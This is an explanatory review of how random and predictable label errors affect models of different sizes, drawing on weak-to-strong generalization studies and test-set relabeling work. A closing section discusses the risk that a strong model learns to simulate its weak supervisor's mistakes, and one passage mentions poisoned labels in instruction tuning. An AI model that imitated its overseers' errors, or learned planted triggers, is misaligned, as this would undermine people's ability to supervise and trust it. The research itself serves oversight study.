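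In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear rule with 20 inputs from examples in the prompt. The example labels were not words. The researchers added random errors to them during training, then tested the models with different amounts of error. The three model sizes had 12, 6 and 3 layers, and the smaller ones also had fewer attention heads and narrower layers.

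When the test prompts had little or no noise, heavy noise in training hurt only the 3-layer model. The two larger models did about as well as models trained on clean examples. When the test prompts were noisy, training with noise helped, and it helped the largest model most. Extra capacity was therefore an advantage here, but even the strongest noise was mild, with a variance of 1 compared with about 20 for the correct labels.

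Other experiments with small transformers give conflicting results on how much label noise in the prompt models can tolerate. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), models that fitted functions from 39 examples did much worse when 10 of the labels were noisy, wherever those 10 appeared in the prompt. But *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) found that models could reproduce the labels in their prompt, 40% of which were flipped, and still classify new inputs perfectly. This is benign overfitting without any change to the weights. It was less reliable when the labels of the new inputs were also noisy. In that case, adding dimensions without strengthening the signal could make the model fail, as it did for the linear classifiers trained on wrong labels.

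## Random mistakes against predictable ones

In most experiments so far, researchers flipped labels at random. But real errors are often predictable, and a larger model may be better at learning them.

### Why a model averages out only what it can't predict

With enough examples, a classifier predicts the most common label among inputs it treats as similar, and which inputs those are depends on the model. Suppose a training set has 1,000 handwritten 4s, 200 of them with a closed top, and the annotators label 160 of those 200 as 9s but get everything else right. A small model that doesn't distinguish closed tops from open ones groups all 1,000 together. Since 840 of them are labeled "4", it classifies them all correctly. A larger model that does make the distinction groups the 200 closed-top 4s separately and gets them all wrong, because 160 of them are labeled "9".

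If the same 160 wrong labels had been spread randomly across the 4s, "4" would be the most common label in both groups, and both models would be right every time. The larger model can still memorize random errors, but each one mostly affects a single training image, while a learned rule affects every new closed-top 4.

The example makes the small model look better than it is, because a closed top also helps to tell 4s from 9s. Extra capacity often lets a model learn both the correct distinction and the annotators' mistake. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, a 2022 paper on tracing label errors, describes a real case in CoNLL, a dataset for finding names in text, where sports teams are often labeled as locations. A model has to recognize sports teams to learn that error.

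For models that predict a number, the trade-off has an exact form. Let $f$ be the correct answer and $e$ the supervisor's predictable error, both as functions of the input. (The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, and the student is the model that trains on them.) The student fits the labels $f+e$ with the best weighted sum of its features. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that with unlimited data its average squared error is

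$$\|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2,$$

where $P$ keeps the part of a function that the student's features can express. The first term is the truth the student misses, and the second is the error it inherits. If the labels also contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, ordinary regression on $n$ examples with $d$ features adds about $\sigma^2 d/n$, as long as $d$ is well below $n$.

Adding features shrinks the first term and raises the other two, while adding examples shrinks only the random term. In the invented numbers below, the average squared label error is 0.25 in every column, and the features can express 10%, 50% and 90% of the predictable error as their number grows.

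| Features | Truth missed | Total, random errors, 10,000 examples | Total, random errors, 100,000 examples | Total, predictable errors, unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.245 |

The largest student is the best by a wide margin when the errors are random, but when they are predictable it does worse than the middle one and barely beats its supervisor (0.25). An added feature helps only if it expresses more of the truth than of the error, so larger size doesn't always hurt, even when the errors are predictable.

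Li and Cai describe two scenarios in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can express. For example, the supervisors' error could be 4 in one direction and 1 in another, with the student having a further error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's total error is then 1 + 2 = 3 if it can't reproduce the larger part, or 4 + 2 = 6 if it can't reproduce the smaller part.

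Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, reached a similar conclusion for supervisors trained on lopsided data, such as pictures in which cows nearly always stand in pastures and camels in deserts. If unusual backgrounds are as rare in the student's data as in the supervisor's, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough labels. If their share differs, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited data, and its gain over the supervisor tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Their analysis covers linear regression, and their experiments on image benchmarks support it.

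### The experiments of Burns and colleagues

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, fine-tuned strong language models on labels from weaker ones. An appendix to the paper tests how the kind of error matters when the accuracy of the labels stays the same. Its main measure is the performance gap recovered,

$$\frac{\text{student on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

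If the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, recovers none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues took the internal features that a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear probes (linear classifiers) on only the first $k$ features. They trained supervisor probes on 10,000 correctly labeled examples, then used them to label 13,000 more for the student probes. A probe with more features can reproduce any probe with fewer, so a student with a larger $k$ than its supervisor could simulate it exactly.

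The students hardly improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors' labels on test questions far more often than those labels were right, so they had learned the errors too. Agreement was below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

They then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched that of the original labels. The students could not predict these random errors, and they became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on.

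In the mixed case, the supervisor used 300 features, and Burns and colleagues flipped some of its labels at random on top of its own mistakes. A student with all the features ended up about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor was before the flips. As the formula predicts, the random mistakes averaged out while the predictable ones stayed.

**Same accuracy, different errors.** Burns and colleagues next returned to their language tasks, all of them two-way classifications. For each one they started from the correct labels and flipped just enough to match the weak supervisor's accuracy, choosing the flips in five ways:

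- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident;
- where that model was right and most confident.

The share of the performance gap recovered varied widely across these simulated errors and the weak supervisor's real labels. The prompt-length flips show why. If the supervisor is 75% accurate, flipping the labels on the longest quarter of the prompts produces labels that fit the simple rule of answering correctly except on long prompts, where the answer is reversed. A student that learns this rule matches every label and scores 75%, the same as the supervisor. Random flips at the same rate follow no such rule, and the correct label stays three times as common as the wrong one.

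Students trained on the weak supervisor's real errors often improved at first and then began to overfit to those errors. They overfit much faster when the flipped labels were on the longest prompts, and often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. Early stopping therefore has much less time to work when the errors follow an easy rule.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked for the student's view. The student could then minimize its training loss by copying that answer, regardless of what it knew about the question. The average gap recovered was 0.002 (± 0.003), compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

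They repeated the test with a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, which makes it easier for the student to disagree with the supervisor. The loss had recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks but recovered only 0.046 (± 0.108) here. The spread is large because the loss still helped on a few tasks.

These experiments are strong evidence that the structure of the errors matters, but they show little about the effect of model size. The probe experiment varied the number of features read from a single model, which is a kind of capacity but doesn't change the quality of the features. The discussion of the other two experiments doesn't break the results down by student size. In the paper's main experiments, the largest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may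 not last, since future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

### Equal error rates, unequal damage

Khan and Misri's 395-million-parameter model lost 3.4 points when 20% of its training labels were replaced at random (symmetric noise). They also tested predictable errors at the same rate, always replacing a given option with the same wrong one, chosen because models trained on clean labels gave it the most probability. For example, questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords. With these errors the model lost 7.4 points, roughly what one would expect from 35% random errors if the loss rises evenly between their runs at 20% and 40%.

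Neither kind of noise changed which label was most common. On the task with twelve options, random replacement left the correct label about 44 times as common as any wrong one, while the partner scheme left it 4 times as common. With unlimited data, a model would have learned the correct labels despite either kind of noise, but this model had 2,818 examples.

They ran only one model size, but they also trained a simple classifier that counts words and character sequences on the same corrupted labels. It lost 6.9 points to random errors and 10.1 to partner errors. The pretrained model lost half as many points to random errors, but still about three-quarters as many to the predictable partner errors. One would expect this if better features mainly help against errors that follow no pattern, although the two classifiers differ in far more than size.

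The evidence has other weaknesses besides the single run per noisy setting. Khan and Misri chose the partners using the test items, which could exaggerate the harm. They didn't try a fixed partner picked at random, so it is unclear whether the harm came from the errors being consistent or from the options being similar. A language model wrote all the data, and when a second model was used to check the test labels, its answers differed from them on 3.5% of items. When the second model picked a different named option, it picked the partner in 16 of 33 cases, so realistic errors may lie between the two schemes.

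A model that trains on its own answers is an extreme case, because it made the errors itself. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained transformers on their own answers to problems with increasingly long numbers. The models tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of the labels, but they did worse with their own faulty answers than with randomly corrupted ones of comparable accuracy. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of self-training in models that read images and text, therefore measures both the number of label errors and how much they overlap with the model's existing mistakes.

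Predictable label errors can do more or less harm than random ones, depending on the task. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet50 on labels from imperfect models and on randomly flipped labels with the same error rate. The imperfect models' labels did more harm on the two-class tasks but less on CIFAR-100, and the results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. They attribute this to where the errors fall. With two classes, the wrong labels cluster on ambiguous images near the boundary, where correct labels matter most. With a hundred classes, an imperfect model may mistake one mammal for another but rarely for a truck, so its errors blur only the boundaries between similar classes.

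The small dataset may also have contributed. Gu and colleagues used about half of the original training data, or 250 images per CIFAR-100 class, which leaves few examples for averaging out random errors. In the formula, the term for random errors is large when $n$ is small and can then exceed the effect of predictable errors. They also drew each label from one of several differently trained models, which made the errors less consistent than those of a single labeler.

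### From BERT to later text models

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) had already found the same contrast in text classification. It tested BERT, a 2018 language model that was then the standard choice for such tasks. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, accuracy fell only about 10% when 70% of the training labels were wrong at random. Within each category, the correct label was still the most common, at 30% against about 23% for each wrong one. With four categories, that lead disappears when 75% of the labels are wrong.

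The realistic errors came from simple rules that labeled news in two African languages, Hausa and Yorùbá. One rule assigned the category "Africa" to any text that mentioned an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy on the Hausa data fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels.

AG-News had 108,000 training texts and Hausa had 2,045, so the Hausa model would have struggled more with errors of any kind. A second analysis in the same study is better evidence. The researchers compared the loss on wrong and correct labels when training stopped. With random errors, the mislabeled text had the higher loss in more than 90% of random pairs of one mislabeled and one correctly labeled text. With the rule-based errors the share was much lower, so BERT was fitting the wrong labels about as fast as the correct ones. The researchers suggest that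 errors that depend on the text are easier to fit, which agrees with the early memorization of real errors in *NoiseBench*.

Methods designed to resist label noise hardly helped. The best one beat ordinary training with early stopping by less than 4% on random errors and less than 1.5% on rule-based errors.

Later work on text supports the contrast. *LlamBERT* (2024) found that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, withstood random mislabeling well but lost more accuracy when the wrong labels came from Llama-2-70b-chat. *AlleNoise* (2024), a benchmark of texts with many classes and real labeling errors, found that methods that work very well against artificial noise failed on these real errors. None of these studies trained several sizes of the same model.

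### Do larger models pick up more of the pattern?

As already reported, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 set with 40% class-conditional noise but not with 60% symmetric noise. This is the clearest sign that the effect of model size depends on the kind of error. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, that larger language models learned deliberately planted, consistent wrong labels more readily than smaller ones.

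Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for the effect in naturally occurring label errors. They had crowdworkers check suspicious labels in the 50,000 ImageNet images commonly used for testing, and found 1,428 images for which most workers agreed on a different label. They then ranked 34 pretrained networks on these images alone, once using the original wrong labels and once using the corrected ones.

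| Network | Rank on original labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 1 |

The networks had not trained on these images, so they can't have memorized the wrong labels. The larger ones apparently learned from the training set how ImageNet's annotators tend to err, and repeated those errors on new images. Thirteen networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. Mislabeled images are rare in the full ImageNet test set, and correcting their labels left the ranking of networks almost unchanged. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of mislabeled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

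The reversal is partly an artifact of how Northcutt and colleagues found the errors. They flagged ImageNet labels that disagreed with a ResNet-50's predictions, and counted a correction only if workers chose the alternative label that the network favored. Every corrected label is therefore one that a ResNet-50 favored, which helps explain why that network ranks second and a smaller ResNet first. A prediction also can't match both the original and the corrected label, so a network that does well on one set of labels tends to do badly on the other.

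They don't claim to have isolated the cause either. The larger networks may have fitted errors in the training labels, or their developers may have tuned them for years against the faulty test labels. The networks also differ in design, and no one trained them at several noise rates.

A predictable error is also harder for a student model to correct when it would have made the same error itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) paired four weak language models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three stronger ones (7 to 9 billion) as students on 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more from the weaker one's labels when their mistakes overlapped less before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between overlap and gain. The correlation fell to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the raw correlation reflects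 that gap.

The same paper compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. As models become more capable, a growing share of the errors in training data that one model labels for another may therefore be ones the second model already tends to make. Extra examples from the same labeler won't remove those errors.

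## How to compare model sizes fairly

The 34 networks that Northcutt and colleagues ranked came from different designers and years, so they differed in more than parameter count. Most comparisons of small and large models have the same problem. Besides training length and the amount of data, the models usually differ in fine-tuning method, pretraining and starting accuracy, and each often needs its own learning rate, which nobody searches for. Any of these differences can make the larger model look more or less robust to wrong labels than it is.

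### Settings tuned for one size

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trained language models with 50 to 400 million parameters from scratch, using three seeds per setting, and fitted curves to the best settings at each size. Over that range, the best learning rate fell by about half and the best batch size grew about fivefold. A learning rate tuned on a small model is therefore too high for a large one. Rolnick and colleagues found that wrong labels call for even lower rates, so reusing the small model's rate probably hurts the large model most in the noisy runs and makes it look less robust than it is.

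In fine-tuning, one learning rate may suit every model size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets. The best learning rate for LoRA was the same at every size, but exceeding it hurt the larger models more. At three times the best rate, the 8-billion-parameter Llama ended up worse than before fine-tuning in all 16 of its runs. The datasets contained no wrong labels by design, so it is unknown whether the best rate is also the same at every size under label noise.

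Using the same penalty on large weights for every model size can bias the comparison toward either smaller or larger models. In the random-feature model of Xue and colleagues, with a noise-to-sample-size ratio of 0.64, the best penalty ($\lambda_0$) is about 0.27 for a network as wide as its input and about 6 for one ten times as wide. The table gives the risk (average squared error against correct labels) when both networks use the same penalty.

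| Penalty | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27, best for the narrow one | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 6, best for the wide one | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The first row would support the claim that width hurts under label noise, and the second would exaggerate how much width helps. If each network uses its own best penalty, the wide one wins by 0.40 to 0.54.

### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

Fully fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use LoRA for the large model and full fine-tuning for the small one, as Li and Sen did in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. With correct labels, the two methods usually perform similarly. O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning reached a lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training only 3% to 13% as many parameters. With wrong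 labels, LoRA's smaller capacity to memorize probably matters more, so using LoRA only for the large model favors that model in the comparison.

Giving every model the same LoRA rank doesn't make the comparison neutral either. An adapter of rank $r$ for a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns has $r(d+k-r)$ independent numbers. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that this count limits how many arbitrary labels the adapter can fit. At rank 64, the count is about 127,000 for a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and about 520,000 for one with 4,096. By this argument, the larger model's adapter can fit about four times as many arbitrary labels, even though its count is only 3% of the matrix's entries, compared with 12% for the smaller model. Steele tested only small models and didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

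### Differences in pretraining

Two model families can behave alike on correct labels and differently on wrong ones. Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar losses in the clean experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, but Qwen tolerated far more wrong reference answers than Llama in the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier. A comparison across families can therefore overstate or understate the effect of size on robustness, depending on which family supplies the larger model. The amount of pretraining matters too. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that too much pretraining makes models harder to fine-tune, so a model that saw more text could look fragile for reasons unrelated to its parameter count.

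A model may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers in pretraining. It can then answer correctly from memory even after fine-tuning on wrong labels. Larger models recall more of their pretraining text, which biases the comparison in their favor. Suppose the large model has memorized the answers to 20% of the test and the small one 5%. If both get 60% of the remaining questions right after noisy fine-tuning, the large model scores 68% and the small one 62%, although they are equally robust.

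Copies of test examples in the fine-tuning data have the opposite effect. Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that 35.2% of the test documents in a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. If an experimenter flipped 40% of the training labels, a model that memorized all the labels could repeat the wrong ones on about 14% of the test set, while a model too small to memorize them would not.

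### Ceilings and seeds

When a model's accuracy is close to 100%, a lot of damage can show up as a small drop. Suppose label noise cuts the odds of a correct answer by two-thirds for both a small model and a large one. The small model's accuracy falls from 80% to 57%, while the large model's falls only from 98% to 94%. The large model looks about six times as robust if we compare points lost, but less robust if we compare how many times larger the error rate becomes, because its error rate nearly triples while the small model's roughly doubles.

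Too few seeds can hide instability. Li and Sen's four Llama-2 runs with 40% of the sentiment labels flipped had a standard deviation of about 31 points. At that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two models at the 5% significance level would require about 600 runs of each. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would require six runs of each. Averages also hide the possibility of collapse. If one run in four collapses, a single-run study has a 75% chance of seeing no collapse, and a five-run study still has a 24% chance.

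### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels can distort a comparison of models, much as wrong validation labels can distort the choice of a checkpoint. Random errors tend to leave the ranking of models unchanged, but systematic errors may change it. If larger models learn more of the annotators' mistakes, a test set with the same mistakes overstates their accuracy.

Northcutt and colleagues estimated the error rates of ten common test sets, including ImageNet, by having crowdworkers check labels that a trained model had flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of five workers agreed with it. For the two largest sets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged labels.

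| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |

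The average label error rate is at least 3.3%. The true rates are higher because the method only finds errors that the model flags. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, 16% were mislabeled, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the rate for the whole set was closer to 20%.

On corrected labels, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 only when Northcutt and colleagues simulated a noisier dataset. They removed correctly labeled images at random, which raised the share of mislabeled ones from 2.9%, and ResNet-18 moved ahead at the 9% mentioned earlier. (These shares only count images with a clear replacement label, so they are lower than the rate in the table.) On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 when the share rose by about 5 points. On the original labels, the more powerful models tended to stay ahead at every share, so someone comparing models on a noisy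 test set could choose the worse one without noticing.

In this simulation, each model's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on the mislabeled images and its accuracy on the rest. The two models tie when 9% of the images are mislabeled, so ResNet-18's lead on those images was about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the others. The simulation also assumes that errors in a noisier dataset would resemble those the method flagged in ImageNet.

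### What later relabeling found

Later work found more errors in ImageNet but less evidence that size causes the reversal. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images with help from models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. Scoring models against the new labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for those trained on ImageNet's labels, but by 5 to 6 points for chatbot-style models that take both images and text as input.

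*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier part of the same project, ranked 13 models. EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's labels, came first on both the old and the new labels, but 12th on the 1,894 images that showed a single class and had a wrong original label. Kisel and colleagues attribute such results to how much a model depends on ImageNet's training labels. The two versions of DINOv3 in the ranking fit this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter version, which classified images by comparing them with labeled ImageNet images, got 27% of those 1,894 images right. The much smaller version, which matched images to class names instead, got 36%.

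Similar results have appeared for text. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well systems identify a word's meaning in a sentence, scoring the same predictions against successively better answer keys. The last correction added 1.7 to 3.8 points for large language models but only 0.3 to 0.7 for systems trained on labeled examples of the task. In document classification, the best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, the best model must have matched nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

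Correcting test labels affects model rankings to varying degrees. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 103 image classifiers. Correcting the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model failed on, moved the top ten models by at most two places. But in *RePOPE* (2025), which relabeled a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, some of the best-ranked models fell to the bottom. Label errors also complicate the use of harder tests to avoid score ceilings. Guo found that 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 models in the main group got wrong were mislabeled, against 11.1% of all images. Of the relabeled ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers.

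### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The Pythia models would suit a fair comparison because their developer, EleutherAI, trained every size on the same text in the same order. Four sizes (160 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters) cover a 75-fold range. The task should have about a dozen classes, and the true labels should already be on record, such as which government department issued a notice. This makes 100,000 correct training labels affordable. The notices should be newer than Pythia's pretraining text and free of duplicates, and several people should check each test label by hand.

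Each model would train on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong. To make predictable errors, the experimenter would label the examples using weak models from another family, chosen to have the desired error rates. To make matching random errors, the experimenter would count how often each weak model mislabeled one class as another, then make the same number of each kind of mistake on randomly chosen examples. The two training sets would then have the same error rate and the same confusion between classes, and would differ only in whether the input predicts the error.

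One clean condition and six noisy ones, four model sizes, and three sample sizes give 84 combinations. For each, the experimenter would try four learning rates with three penalties and choose the best setting by accuracy on correctly labeled validation data, once at the best epoch and once at the last. The experimenter would then run the chosen settings with five new seeds, because reusing the tuning seed would favor lucky runs.

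Two smaller sets of runs would test the causes. One would train on 10,000 examples with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The other would train on 100,000 examples from random weights, which removes the pretrained features but keeps the model's capacity.

| Part | Combinations | Tuning runs | Final runs (at most) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, three sample sizes | 84 | 1,008 | 840 | 1,848 |
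| LoRA, one sample size | 28 | 336 | 280 | 616 |
| Random starting weights, one sample size | 28 | 336 | 280 | 616 |
| All | 140 | 1,680 | 1,400 | 3,080 |

This experiment is big but not unrealistic, since O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs for their main sweep alone, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter model would take about three quarters of the computation. Scaling rules could reduce the computation needed for tuning. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that, with such rules, the best learning rate for a 58-million-parameter model was only slightly worse on a model eight times as large than the larger model's own best rate. This result would first need to be checked with wrong labels on a few combinations.

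With five seeds per size, an experiment can detect differences of about 5 points between two sizes if the standard deviation between runs is 3 points. If some runs collapse, the share of collapsed runs is more informative than the average across runs.

### What each view predicts

| View | Effect of size at a fixed amount of data | Effect of more data | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
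| Larger models are more robust | Larger models lose fewer points and keep their lead | Helps every size | The drop grows with size even at the best epoch |
| Larger models are hurt more | Larger models lose more points, most of all at the last epoch | Shrinks the extra harm when errors are random | The drop stays flat or shrinks with size at 40% noise and the last epoch |
| Data matter more than size | Little or none | Closes most of the gap to the clean run when errors are random | Size changes the drop by more than a tenfold increase in data does |

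The data view also leads to a numerical prediction. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over twelve classes, each label carries about a third as much information as a correct one, by the mutual-information formula. At every model size, 100,000 such labels should therefore give an accuracy between those of the clean runs on 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The formula assumes random errors, so the prediction doesn't apply when the errors follow a pattern.

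The random-weights runs would separate the two arguments for larger models. Without pretraining, the advantage of size should disappear if it comes from better features, but some of it should remain, especially at the last epoch, if it comes from spare dimensions. The LoRA runs would test the opposing view, that larger models lose more accuracy because they have more room to memorize. If that view is right, the extra drop should shrink when only a low-rank adapter is trained, and it should shrink more for random errors than for predictable ones, which a model can learn as a rule without memorizing each example.

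## What this means for supervising more capable models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answer is better, which works as long as people can tell. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could check reliably. A person or weaker model labeling such work will get some labels wrong, often on examples the stronger model understands better.

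Burns and colleagues describe a hopeful outcome and a worrying one. A strong pretrained model may already represent the task well internally, so the supervisor only has to show which of the model's abilities is wanted, and the model can ignore the supervisor's mistakes. But a model trained to match a supervisor's labels may instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including the mistakes. Earlier theoretical work calls this the "human simulator" problem.

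### How a student could outgrow its supervisor

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a mechanism by which a strong student model could outperform its weak supervisor. Both models can use the easy patterns in the data, but only the student can use the hard ones. The supervisor labels examples with an easy pattern fairly accurately. When such an example also contains a hard pattern, the student can learn what the hard pattern means and then use it on examples that have no easy pattern.

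Suppose a reviewer rejects programs that crash, and the student also detects when a program lets two processes change the same data at once. If 1,000 of 10,000 programs have this flaw and also crash, the reviewer rejects them, and the student can learn from those rejections that the flaw is bad. Only those 1,000 programs are useful examples of the flaw.

The result also depends on how the reviewer labels programs that have the flaw but don't crash. If those labels are close to coin flips, they largely cancel out and the student still learns that the flaw is bad. Shin and colleagues assume something like this. If the reviewer approves all of these programs because they ran, the rule "reject whatever crashes" fits every label, and a student that learns it is no better than the reviewer.

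### GPT-4-family students and weaker supervisors

Burns and colleagues tested this with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The larger model outperformed the small one in nearly every setting, but how much it closed the gap to a larger model trained on correct labels depended on the task.

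| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles (finding the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low |

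A larger student was an advantage on the language tasks but not on chess, where more of its ability went unused. The preference task, which is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, had the worst results.

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the supervisors' errors. But larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them and trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes, as Li and Cai do, that a student inherits only the mistakes its features can express.

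This is the best evidence that larger pretrained models resist a supervisor's real errors, which are partly predictable. But when a question has only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right. On such questions, lower agreement with the supervisor's wrong answers is the same thing as higher accuracy, so it isn't separate evidence of robustness.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once, so it was learning the supervisor's general errors rather than memorizing individual examples. On the preference task, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap than training to the end. On the language tasks the gain was 15 points, but a developer who had only the weak labels to decide when to stop would have gained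 only 5.

Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would make a student model imitate its supervisor perfectly, including its errors. A larger student can therefore make fewer of its supervisor's errors than a smaller one and still lose more accuracy after its accuracy peaks.

The confidence loss described earlier raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. In chess, training a chain of models, each labeling data for a slightly larger one, helped. On the preference task, first training the student to generate the conversations, without any preference labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding ideal early stopping brought the total to 30–40%.

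Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. Their student models had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, but future models will probably have learned from human text to predict what people think and say, which may make human errors much easier to copy. The student models had also probably seen similar tasks done at a human level during pretraining, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in the training text and may be harder to draw out.

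### Replications with open models

In 2025, several teams tried the same setup on open models. The table gives the share of the gap they recovered before adding their own methods.

| Supervisor and student | Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Text classification, unfamiliar kind of text | 11% |
| Qwen, 0.5 and 7 billion | Same | 30% |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7% |
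| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | MATH (harder problems) | 36% |
| DeepSeek models | GSM8K | 51% |
| DeepSeek models | MATH | 66% |

The first two rows come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) and the other four from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). All the students beat their supervisors, some only narrowly. Llama's 11% is a gain of 0.4 points, from 68.2% to 68.6%, when correct labels would have given 72.2%. The confidence loss recovered less than plain fine-tuning for both text-classification pairs (0.5% for Llama and 18% for Qwen). This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that the confidence loss mainly helps when the gap between supervisor and student is very large.

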